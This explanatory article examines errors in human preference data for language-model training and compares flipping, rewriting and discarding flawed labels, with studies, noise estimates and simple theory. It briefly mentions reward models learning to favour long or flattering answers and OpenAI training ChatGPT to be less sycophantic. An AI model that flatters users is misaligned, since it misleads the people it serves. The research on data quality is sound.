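# Flawed Human Feedback: Correct It with a Model or Discard It?

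## What goes wrong in human feedback, and what can be done about it?

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text. This makes it fluent but not necessarily useful, since a likely continuation of a question need not be a good answer. Developers therefore train the model further on human feedback, mainly answers people wrote for it to imitate and choices people made between two answers. Some of this feedback is wrong, careless or harmful. A developer who finds a bad example can discard it or have another model correct it. Correction keeps more data, but people who later use the data will expect human judgement in places where a model's has replaced it.

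### How feedback becomes training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out a recipe that much later work follows. OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test and gave them prompts, mostly ones its customers had typed. One prompt, for example, asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A contractor would write five decent ideas, such as taking a short course or moving to another team, and that answer is a *demonstration*. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce demonstrations. OpenAI's set covered about 13,000 prompts.

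Comparing answers is easier than writing them, so the contractors also ranked the model's answers to some 33,000 prompts. The basic unit of such data is the *preference pair*, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking which answer the person preferred (the chosen one) over the other (the rejected one). The most widely used public collection is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), with about 160,000 pairs. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reprints an HH pair in which a user asks for side dishes to go with chicken. The chosen answer lists potatoes, rice, salad and fries. In the rejected answer, the assistant says there are some great ones and asks whether the user would like to hear them.

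A *reward model* turns such choices into scores. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a labeller preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of three points raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 95%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model.

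Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with the separate reward model. They showed that the language model which best satisfies this objective already contains the reward. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so developers can fit the language model to the pairs directly. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

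DPO takes a larger step on a pair the more strongly the model's current ordering disagrees with the label. This is sensible when the label is right, but if the label is wrong and the model had the order right, the bad label gets one of the largest steps. DPO also uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so it can train on a pair of terrible answers as readily as on a pair of good ones. Where no suitable SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the chosen answers, so every chosen answer becomes a demonstration.

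Many people still do this work. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users, and that Anthropic confirmed it also uses human review.

### What goes wrong

The simplest defect is a slip. In one HH pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The rejected answer suggests a dog bed and toys, while the chosen answer advises talking with the dog and letting it explain what it needs. Somebody misread or misclicked, and almost anyone who looks at the pair again will recognize the mistake.

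Other pairs are labelled correctly and are still bad. For the harmless part of HH, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful replies and then pick the more harmful of two, with no other criterion. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 answers that this process labelled "harmless". Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused or explained the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or printing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the other answer was worse. In one such pair, which Yeh and colleagues quote, a user asks whether to rob a neighbour late at night, and both answers help with the planning. The labeller made no error, but the form had no option for marking both answers as bad.

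Vague prompts cause a different problem. Another HH user asks for more things to do in San Diego. The chosen answer suggests Lego Land and the zoo, while the rejected one suggests shops and craft beer. The label reflects one labeller's holiday preferences, and another labeller could reasonably have chosen the other answer.

Some labellers cannot judge the task at all. When they cannot check a claim, they may go by its tone instead. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write answers that varied in assertiveness, and found that this changed how many factual errors people perceived. They also found that overall preference scores give too little weight to factuality.

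Labellers as a group may favour long answers or flattery, or dislike refusals. This produces a *systematic error*, which follows some feature of the examples and so does not average out with more data. If labellers choose wrongly at random on a tenth of all pairs, the mistakes hurt long and short answers equally often, and the average choice still favours the better answer. If those mistakes all favour the longer answer, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. OpenAI evidently worries about flattery, since Cox's documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, look for such biases by estimating how much each labelled pair changes a reward model's performance.

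Finding out whether a dataset has a particular bias requires measurement. *SEAL* (2024) tagged the answers in HH for a list of features and found refusals in 4.8% of chosen answers and 4.8% of rejected ones. So HH as a whole shows no bias against refusals, though opposite biases in its helpful and harmless parts could cancel out.

The last cause, a newer one, is contractors secretly submitting text or labels they took from an AI. On 22 September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for this. Some projects had more than ten thousand workers, according to one of the internal documents Cox obtained. Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed said that people had been let go for using AI. One contractor admitted doing it and shared what they presented as a termination letter,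 which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. The internal guidance tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software, calling it unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead. Warning signs include repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work.

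This is good evidence that the practice exists and that the firms know about it. It doesn't show how common the practice is, because it covers only people careless enough to be noticed. The warning signs also work mainly on prose. If a contractor asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and copies its verdict, the contractor submits only a click, which has no writing style to recognise.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific reported using them for open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers had seen AI-written ones, and six of those 44 kept such answers in the data without any special treatment. Crowdworkers on an open platform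 may well behave differently from contractors who risk dismissal, so these figures can't be applied directly to OpenAI's projects.

Cox also spoke to a contractor with experience at various AI companies who deliberately gave bad feedback, sometimes choosing answers at random and sometimes picking the worst one.

### How much of it is wrong

The *noise rate* of a dataset, $p$, is the share of its labels that are wrong. It can't be measured directly, so researchers compare the labels with new human judgements or with a model's. Yeh and colleagues counted how many of eight high-scoring public reward models agreed with each HH label. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, software that flags an example when a trained classifier's predictions contradict its label.

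| Dataset | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 25.8% of labels opposed by at least five of eight reward models; 7.1% by all eight | Model committee (Yeh and colleagues) |
| HH, 160 pairs | 25% "rejected is better", another 25% "both are bad" | Three people relabelled (Yeh and colleagues) |
| HH, harmless part | 43.7% of chosen answers harmful | Hand audit (Chehbouni and colleagues) |
| HH | 39.0% flagged | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) |
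| SHP | 47.8% flagged | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) |
| UltraFeedback | 6.1% flagged | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) |
| HelpSteer | 3.6% flagged | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% flagged | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) |

Most of these numbers are not noise rates, so using them as noise rates in a formula would be a mistake. The Cleanlab figure for HH looks especially inflated. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in HH, and their method scores each answer separately. If the figure counts answers rather than pairs, a good answer that lost to a better one can look mislabelled even though the pair is labelled correctly.

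Reward models like those in the committee typically learn from collections such as UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4, so the committee's rejection of a human label partly reflects GPT-4's preferences. The eight models were also unanimous, for or against the human label, on only 44% of pairs. But when three people relabelled a sample, they sided with the original label more often as more of the models did. Where all eight models and most of the relabellers opposed the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to plain mislabelling and the rest to other causes, such as a subjective question or two bad answers. Even this much agreement therefore does not isolate labelling mistakes.

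Relabelling by people is better evidence, but the 25% in the table is probably too high for HH as a whole. Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each of four groups, sorted by how much the committee agreed with the label. The group with no agreement makes up 7% of HH but a quarter of the sample. The relabellers, all members of the researchers' laboratory, also agreed only moderately with each other (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

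Even estimates of the share of harmful answers vary widely by source. *SEAL* tagged 94.2% of the chosen answers in HH as harmless, leaving 5.8%. The hand audit's figure of 43.7% applies only to the harmless part, which is about 27% of the dataset, but it implies that at least 11.8% of all chosen answers are harmful, twice as many.

### What can be done about it

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, describe cleaning preference data as finding the unreliable pairs, then removing them or correcting their labels by flipping them. Their detectors are reward models, rules of thumb such as the quality of the prompt, and a language model acting as *judge*, which scores or compares the answers. In their tests, removing pairs generally worked better than flipping labels. But there are other treatments, and the right choice depends largely on what is wrong with the example.

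A developer can keep a flagged example, which is reasonable if the flag is weak. *Discarding* it (or filtering it out) removes the bad example whichever of the listed defects it has, but also loses whatever the example could have taught. *Reweighting* keeps the example but makes it count for less in training. The remaining treatments are attempts to repair the data. *Flipping* swaps the chosen and rejected answers. *Rewriting* replaces the text of a demonstration with a model's version, and can also supply a new answer for a preference pair. The model that does the relabelling or rewriting is the *reviser*. Finally, the developer can pay a person to review the example again.

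| Defect | Flip | Rewrite | Ask a person again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in labelling | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Two bad answers | No | Yes, if the new answer is good | Only exposes the problem, and only with a "both are bad" option |
| Vague prompt | No | Partly: the new answer can ask what the user wants | No, though several votes show the split |
| Labeller who cannot judge | Only if the reviser can | Only if the reviser can | Only if the person is an expert |
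| Systematic taste | Where the taste decided the label | Yes, but the reviser has tastes too | Not if the next person shares it |
| Copied from an AI | No | No | Yes, if the person does the work |

Flipping the label is the simplest repair, but it applies to the fewest cases. It assumes that one answer is better and that the label favors the worse one. Both answers in the burglary pair give burglary tips, so swapping the labels trains the model towards the other set of tips. Flipping would work very well on the labels where the contractor who sabotaged the ratings deliberately picked the worse answer. Someone who always picks the worse answer gives as much information as someone who always picks the better one, and flipping recovers all of it. But the same contractor also chose some answers at random, and those labels are worthless whether or not they are flipped. A developer would have to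 know which labels were which.

Text copied from an AI poses a different problem. It may be good text, but it is falsely presented as a person's writing. Having a model revise it doesn't fix this, because the result is still written by a model. Of the 44 researchers who had found such answers in their data, 25 excluded them and 12 kept them but labeled them as probably AI-written.

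## How can a mistake be told from a disagreement?

Flipping, rewriting and discarding all start with deciding that an example is bad. Few people would dispute that for the dog that should explain what it wants for Christmas, but in the choice between Lego Land and craft beer there may be nothing to correct. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats variation in labels as noise if it comes from a mistake or an unclear task, and as signal if it comes from the labellers' beliefs and experience. This definition is sensible, but the label alone doesn't reveal the cause.

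### Why one label per pair is not enough

Suppose that on some kind of pair, labellers pick answer B a quarter of the time and answer A otherwise. Let $q$ be the share of people who really prefer B, and $e$ the chance that a person clicks the answer they don't prefer. Then

$$P(\text{label is B}) = q(1-e) + (1-q)e$$

If 25% of labels favour B, it could be because everyone prefers A but a quarter of clicks are slips, or because a quarter of people prefer B and nobody slips. More labels of the same kind can't distinguish these two cases. Adding a second labeller to each pair doesn't help either, because two people picked at random agree 62.5% of the time in both cases ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$). Asking the same person twice does help, because people always repeat their answer if the labels differ only by taste, but do so just 62.5% of the time if they differ only because of slips.

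Suppose five labellers compare two responses, A and B. Ana, Ben and Chloe choose A, while Dev and Ema choose B. A week later, the developer asks all five again without showing them their first answers.

- All five repeat their choice. This looks like a real disagreement. If everyone actually preferred A and slipped a quarter of the time, the chance of repeating this exact split would be under 3% ($0.75^3 \times 0.25^2$).
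- Dev and Ema switch to A and the others stay. The two votes for B were probably slips.
- Ana and Ben switch to B, while Dev and Ema switch to A. The total is 3 to 2 again, but four of the five have changed their answer, so the pair is probably a toss-up for most of them.

The developer therefore has to track individuals, not just totals. One or two changes among five people are hard to interpret, so the test is more useful over many pairs.

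### Asking people again

The nearest real counterpart to this example is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, where one answer drew on stored facts about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called that answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time, not far above chance, when they had called it "slightly better".

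If slips are independent and occur with the same probability $e$ on every comparison, a person repeats a choice with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, so a 68% repeat rate corresponds to a slip rate of 20%. That estimate is probably a little high, because a move to "about the same" also counts as a change. The researchers responded by discarding all but the "much better" pairs when they tested their models.

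Other studies also measured agreement between people. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had bilingual crowdworkers decide twice whether each of 96 texts was hateful. *Consistency is Key* (2023) covers four tasks, each with 50 items that earlier labellers had disagreed about.

| Task | People | Interval | Agree with themselves | Agree with each other |
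|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chatbot answer (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 10 | 3 days | 68.0% | Each judged their own pairs |
| Hate speech (Abercrombie and colleagues) | 22 | 2 to 8 weeks | 74.5% | 64.2% |
| Offensive language (*Consistency is Key*) | 16 | 2 weeks | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment (same study) | 16 | 2 weeks | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (same study) | 16 | 2 weeks | 72.6% | 58.6% |
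| What a pronoun or phrase refers to (same study) | 16 | 2 weeks | 80.5% | 76.2% |

If people differed only through slips, they would agree with each other as often as with themselves, so the gap between the last two columns points to real disagreement. On the simple model above, the hate-speech figures imply that people slip about 15% of the time and that two people's settled opinions differ on about a fifth of the texts. The majority vote was steadier than individuals were on average, staying the same on 88.4% of texts. Individuals' self-agreement ranged from 91.6% down to 20.0%. The lowest figure is far worse than chance and hard to explain, since that person passed every attention check.

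Few researchers collect such data. *Consistency is Key* searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported self-agreement. Repeating judgments costs money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) points out that the extra work can make people tired and careless.

### Where the repeat test misleads

*Consistency is Key* tests whether these two measures can sort items. An item would count as subjective if people disagreed with each other but each stayed consistent, and as ambiguous or badly labelled if they neither agreed nor stayed consistent. Two specialists read the items and classed them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classes had no significant relation to the measured agreement. This check was weak, because the specialists barely agreed with each other on some tasks. Even so, a stable split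 is not proof of a difference in values.

People can be consistently mistaken, giving the same wrong answer each time they are asked. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. The researchers fitted simple rules to each person's labels and compared them with rules fitted to experts' labels. This showed that some raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user had behaved badly, even if the reply was fine.

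The test also fails in the other direction, because a person can change an answer without having made a mistake. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 44 cases where one person gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. It's hard to see any preference in those scores. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which could fairly be seen as balanced or as evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to having no real preference, 14 to preferences people made up on the spot, and four to problems such as careless reading. They inferred these causes from the content, so the split is an interpretation.

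Some label changes are small. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), an expert regraded 232 images for visibility after three months and changed 54% of the exact labels. But among the images that received a visibility grade both times, 94% of the grades stayed within one step. A rater comparing two almost equally good answers faces the same difficulty, but the form may not offer a middle grade.

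Asking people to explain their labels helps separate mistakes from disagreements. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first made the second true, false or neither, and explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names attached. They upheld 88.6% of their own, but on 188 of the 500 items at least one person rejected an explanation they had written. Removing the rejected labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average number of different labels per item fell only from about 1.8 to 1.5, so mistakes accounted for some of the variation, but most of it remained.

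This method can confuse persuasion with error, because people reread their reasons alongside everyone else's and may withdraw one that wasn't a mistake. In one item, the first sentence says the price of newspaper preprints may be "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second says they can cost as much as $5. One person called this a contradiction and later withdrew the explanation, though two of the other three found it acceptable. Open discussion has a similar limit. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, found that whether crowdworkers settle a dispute depends partly on why they disagreed and partly on how much and how well they discuss it. Agreement can also mislead, because people may choose the same label for different reasons, as they did in about 13% of the items studied in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023).

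### Why labellers disagree, and how far groups differ

Judgments of preference pairs can depend a lot on taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. Four people judged each of 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and three to five people judged each of 12,000 in HelpSteer2. Labellers favoured opposite answers on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

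The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often several to a pair. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting accounted for 20% and 32%, and vague prompts for 20% and 22%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste and not labelling error. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because their list of causes has a category for errors in the answers but none for labellers' slips, and each labeller voted only once. A difference in length could explain why two people disagree, but the answers would still differ in length if one person had misclicked.

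Raters' backgrounds explain little of how strict they are overall, but raters from different backgrounds can disagree sharply on particular items. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed eight safety datasets and found that demographic traits and cultural region, taken separately, each accounted for about 5% of the variation in overall strictness. Yet when a comment asked how many decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up", all five raters from more traditional countries objected, while none of the eight from secular, self-expression-oriented countries did.

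Saakyan and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of items would seem unsafe to exactly one of four cultural groups. They count an item if such a split is more likely than not, sometimes based on as few as three raters per group. Raising the threshold to a 70% probability lowers the figure to about 3%. Even so, a developer who never recruits from the group that objects won't discover the objection by retesting.

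*NUTMEG* (2025), a statistical model, uses labellers' backgrounds to help tell mistakes from disagreements. It estimates each labeller's competence while allowing for consistent differences between groups, so a view that a group shares need not count against its members. This can protect a minority only if someone recorded the trait its members share.

### Who may overrule a label?

The clearest reason to overrule a rater is that they misread the item. A rater who judged the user instead of the chatbot answered a different question, so replacing the label doesn't override their opinion of the chatbot.

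A mistake is harder to tell from a disagreement when the labeller read the item correctly but would retract the choice on reflection. The labeller can settle the question by retracting the choice. A reviser that makes the change instead is predicting what the labeller would think, and may be wrong.

Sometimes a developer changes feedback because it rejects the preference. It can flip users' votes against refusals, for example, without believing that anyone misclicked. Oesterling and colleagues describe raters who marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. Experts labelled such replies safe, but the researchers think the raters have a point because the safety policy is unclear. A company may reasonably decide that changing the subject is acceptable, or that flattery is unacceptable even if many labellers like it. That is a policy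 decision, and recording it as an error correction would misrepresent what the labellers thought.

People who favour correction can appeal to preference purification, an idea from behavioural economics that the preferences that matter are those a person would have without errors of reasoning. On this view, acting on someone's hasty click may serve them worse than acting on their considered judgement. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes each person has an inner rational agent whose true preferences are hidden by their psychology. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification needs no such agent if it is based on structural rationality, roughly the coherence of a person's attitudes. Neither work is about training data, and an actual retraction avoids much of the dispute because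 it comes from a real person rather than a hypothetical rational one.

A reviser should have this authority only if it predicts people well. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model with access to users' stored facts predicted their clear preferences 59.6% of the time. A model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%, close to the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their own choices. So a reviser trained on the right people may do much better than an off-the-shelf judge. But both models were predicting clicks, and nobody had asked these users to reflect.

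Discarding a label is more cautious than flipping it, because a flipped label records a choice the labeller never made. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting responses that reflect no preference, though their reason is that these responses carry no information. HelpSteer2's original release also left out the pairs with high disagreement.

But discarding inconsistent raters can change which views the remaining data represent. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters were also more permissive, scoring harm about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Someone who favors discarding could reply that these raters' answers were unreliable anyway. The researchers acknowledge that the effect of removing them on the quality of a reward model remains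 untested.

Barbara Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues for keeping the variation. Plank prefers that word to "disagreement", which implies that the views can't all hold. A reward model fitted to the 3 to 2 split among the five labellers above would put A ahead by about 0.4 points, giving it a 60% chance of winning. Flipping the two votes for B makes the result 5 to 0, and deleting them makes it 3 to 0. Either way, the labellers look unanimous, so training will keep pushing the two scores apart. Discarding the whole pair avoids this but still loses the minority's view. Using the split as the training target, known as a soft label, preserves that view.

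*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) offers some support from a different setting, combining the verdicts of many AI judges. Keeping all the judges usually gave better probability estimates than keeping only the most accurate few. However, Li's method learns how far to trust each judge from examples with known right answers, and questions of taste have no such answers.

The strongest argument against keeping every label is that Weber-Genzel and colleagues' labellers rejected 11.4% of their own explanations. Keeping a label that its own labeller has rejected does not protect a minority view. Plank assumes that people usually give their best judgement, which leaves room for such mistakes. A developer who wants to keep every view therefore still needs to let labellers withdraw their mistakes.

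## When does theory favour correcting a label over discarding it?

Correcting a label may be the wrong choice even when the label is plainly a mistake and not a matter of taste, because a reviser that flips bad labels will also flip some good ones. Developers can use theory to work out how many good labels a reviser can flip before discarding becomes the better choice.

The usual starting point is a noise model that Angluin and Laird introduced in 1988. In this model, each example's correct label has the same probability $p$ of being flipped, independent of the other labels and the example's content. If $p$ is below one half, a learner with enough examples can still find the right rule.

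### What a wrong label costs

A very simple classifier can learn from preference pairs in which each answer is described by numbers, such as its length and its count of factual errors. For each pair, $x$ is the list of the first answer's numbers minus the second's. The true label $y$ is +1 if the first answer is really better and -1 if the second is, and the recorded label $\hat y$ may be wrong. The classifier averages $\hat y x$, which is the chosen answer's numbers minus the rejected answer's, over all pairs. It then prefers whichever answer lies further in the direction of that average.

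Suppose $x = y\mu + z$, where $\mu$ is the real difference between better and worse answers and $z$ is random variation. Adding up $n$ pairs gives

$$\sum_i \hat y_i x_i = \Big(\sum_i \hat y_i y_i\Big)\mu + \sum_i \hat y_i z_i$$

The product $\hat y_i y_i$ is +1 for a right label and -1 for a wrong one, so each wrong label cancels a right one. Ten labels with two wrong contribute eight minus two, or six, and in general the first term is about $n(1-2p)\mu$. The random parts in the second term partly cancel, so their sum grows only as $\sqrt n$. Flipping labels doesn't change its typical size, because $z$ is as likely to point one way as the other. The ratio of useful to random is therefore proportional to $\sqrt n(1-2p)$, and its square is the usable signal:

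$$S = n(1-2p)^2$$

$S$ is the number of perfectly labelled pairs that would be worth as much as the flawed set. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, 10,000 pairs are worth 2,500 clean ones, and if 40% are wrong, they are worth only 400.

*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025) analyses this classifier and shows that its error shrinks roughly exponentially as $n(1-2p)^2/d$ grows, where $d$ is the number of features. The paper also proves that any method in its setting needs on the order of $d/(1-2p)^2$ examples, so the squared margin isn't specific to averaging. But a large language model is a far more complicated learner, so the formula is only a guide to how it will behave.

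Labelling more pairs can produce more signal than cleaning the labels of fewer, even though the signal grows with the square of the margin and only in proportion to the number of pairs. Suppose a developer can pay for 9,000 labels, each with a 25% chance of being wrong. Labelling 9,000 pairs once gives a signal of 2,250. Labelling 3,000 pairs three times and taking the majority lowers the error rate to about 16%, but the signal is only about 1,420. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) similarly conclude that, for their own algorithm, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer repeatedly if the workers are good enough.

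### A break-even rule

The formula yields a simple rule for flagged labels. The rule is an illustration, not a published theorem. Suppose a detector leaves $k$ labels alone, with margin $m_k$, and flags $f$ labels, which would have margin $m_f$ after flipping. Discarding the flagged labels leaves a signal of $k m_k^2$. Flipping them gives $k+f$ labels, and the signal is

$$\frac{(k m_k + f m_f)^2}{k+f}$$

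Writing $r = f/k$ and comparing the two, flipping wins when

$$\frac{m_f}{m_k} > \frac{\sqrt{1+r}-1}{r}$$

The right-hand side is close to 0.5 when the detector flags few labels and falls to 0.41 when it flags half. If the kept labels are nearly all correct, $m_k$ is close to 1, so $m_f$ must exceed about one half, which means more than about three in four flips must be correct.

Flipping flagged labels can be worse than discarding them even when most of the flips are right. A set of flips that is 60% right points the right way on balance, but its margin is only 0.2, and each flipped pair adds as much random variation as a clean one. By the same algebra, the original labels are good enough to keep if fewer than about one flag in four is right, and discarding is best between one in four and three in four.

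A developer who audits flagged labels has to record pairs with no right answer separately from correct labels flagged by mistake. If both answers help with a burglary, for example, either label adds random variation and no signal. If 60% of flagged labels are wrong and the other 40% belong to such pairs, the margin after flipping is 0.6, and flipping is better than discarding. If the other 40% are correct, the margin is 0.2, and discarding is better.

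Here are two cases with 10,000 pairs, of which 2,500 have wrong labels.

| | Better detector | Worse detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels flagged | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Right labels flagged | 750 | 1,125 |
| Share of flags that are right | 73% | 57% |
| Share needed for flipping to win | 70% | 67% |
| Signal if untouched | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Signal after discarding | 5,390 | 3,920 |
| Signal after flipping | 5,625 | 3,310 |

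The required shares are below 75% because the kept labels still contain some errors. With the worse detector, flipping still beats doing nothing, so a developer who compared only those two options would miss that discarding is better. Flipping gains 4% over discarding in the first case but loses 16% in the second, so a developer who is unsure of their detector has good reason to discard. With a perfect detector, flipping would be worth a third more than discarding (10,000 against 7,500).

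Not every flagged label needs the same treatment. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 2011; first published in 1999) trains several classifiers on part of the data and uses them to check the rest. A majority filter discards an example when more than half of the classifiers disagree with its label, and a consensus filter discards it only when all of them disagree with the label. Filtering improved accuracy at noise rates of up to 30%. The consensus filter discarded less good data but kept more bad data, so Brodley and Friedl recommend it when data are scarce.

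Their distinction is even more useful if flipping is an option. Suppose three detectors make independent mistakes, and each catches 80% of wrong labels while wrongly flagging 20% of right ones. In the same 10,000 pairs, all three would flag 1,340 labels, of which 96% would be wrong. Exactly two would flag another 1,680, of which only 57% would be wrong. Discarding both groups gives a signal of about 5,980, flipping both gives 6,270, and flipping the unanimous group while discarding the split one gives 7,090.

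Brodley and Friedl point out that a majority vote is no better than one classifier at finding wrong labels if the classifiers all miss the same ones. They also warn that an unusual but correct example can look exactly like an error.

Theoretical guarantees for discarding can also fail when the data has many features. *Leveraging Data Symmetries to Select an Optimal Subset of Training Data* (2026) studies a filter that relies on whether neighbouring examples share a label. Comparing neighbours can approximate the best possible classifier, and so find a near-optimal subset, when there are few features, but this approximation breaks down when there are many.

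Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2005), in *Learning from Data of Variable Quality*, work out which sources of labels to use when each has its own error rate, and give efficient algorithms for finding the best subset. If each contractor is a source, the break-even rule gives a rough answer. A contractor who supplies a small share of the labels is worth keeping if their margin is at least about half everyone else's. If the others are wrong 5% of the time, this contractor can be wrong up to about 27% of the time.

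### Letting a model relabel its own training data

Das and colleagues test both treatments using the model itself as the reviser, which costs almost nothing. They train a model on noisy labels, have it predict a label for every training example, and train it again from scratch. In *full retraining*, the predictions replace all the original labels. In *consensus-based retraining*, the model trains only on examples where its prediction matches the original label. The methods differ only when the prediction and the label disagree, in which case full retraining corrects the label and consensus-based retraining discards the example.

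A model can learn from its own predictions if the two classes lie far apart. A mislabelled example deep inside one class then has many correctly labelled neighbours, so the model will usually predict its true class, and its predictions can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. In a simulation with 50 features, 300 examples and 40% of labels wrong, full retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.7% when the classes were well separated, but accuracy stayed at 68% when they were closer together.

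Das and colleagues prove that full retraining improves the averaging classifier under certain conditions. A straight boundary must separate the two classes with some room to spare, and chance must flip the labels independently. The noise rate $p$ must also be close enough to one half, and, for a fixed separation, the number of examples must satisfy

$$N\log N \lesssim n \lesssim dN$$

where $N$ stands for $d/(1-2p)^2$ and $\lesssim$ ignores constant factors. The lower limit exists because the first model must be more accurate than the labels before its predictions can improve on them. Das and colleagues think the upper limit may only reflect their method of proof. Wider separation reduces the number of examples needed. These conditions describe how the requirement grows and can't serve as exact cut-offs: the simulation had 300 examples, while $N$ alone is 1,250.

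Retraining helps more when labels are noisier because of how $p$ enters the error bounds. The exponent contains $(1-2p)^2$ in the first model's bound and approximately $1-2p$ in the bound after retraining. When 45% of labels are wrong ($p = 0.45$), the first term is 0.01 and the second is about 0.1. When few labels are wrong, the two terms are nearly equal and retraining adds little.

The proof covers only full retraining, but consensus-based retraining did better in the experiments. Most of the experiments deliberately add noise to labels to protect the privacy of the people the labels describe. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and AG News sorts news articles into four. The third column below is not in the paper but follows from its figures.

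| Dataset | Original labels right | Predictions right where they differ from the label | Accuracy before retraining | Replace all labels | Keep only matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most noise | 33% | about 52% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10, least noise | 77% | about 68% | 85.2% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100, most noise | 22% | about 19% | 23.5% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
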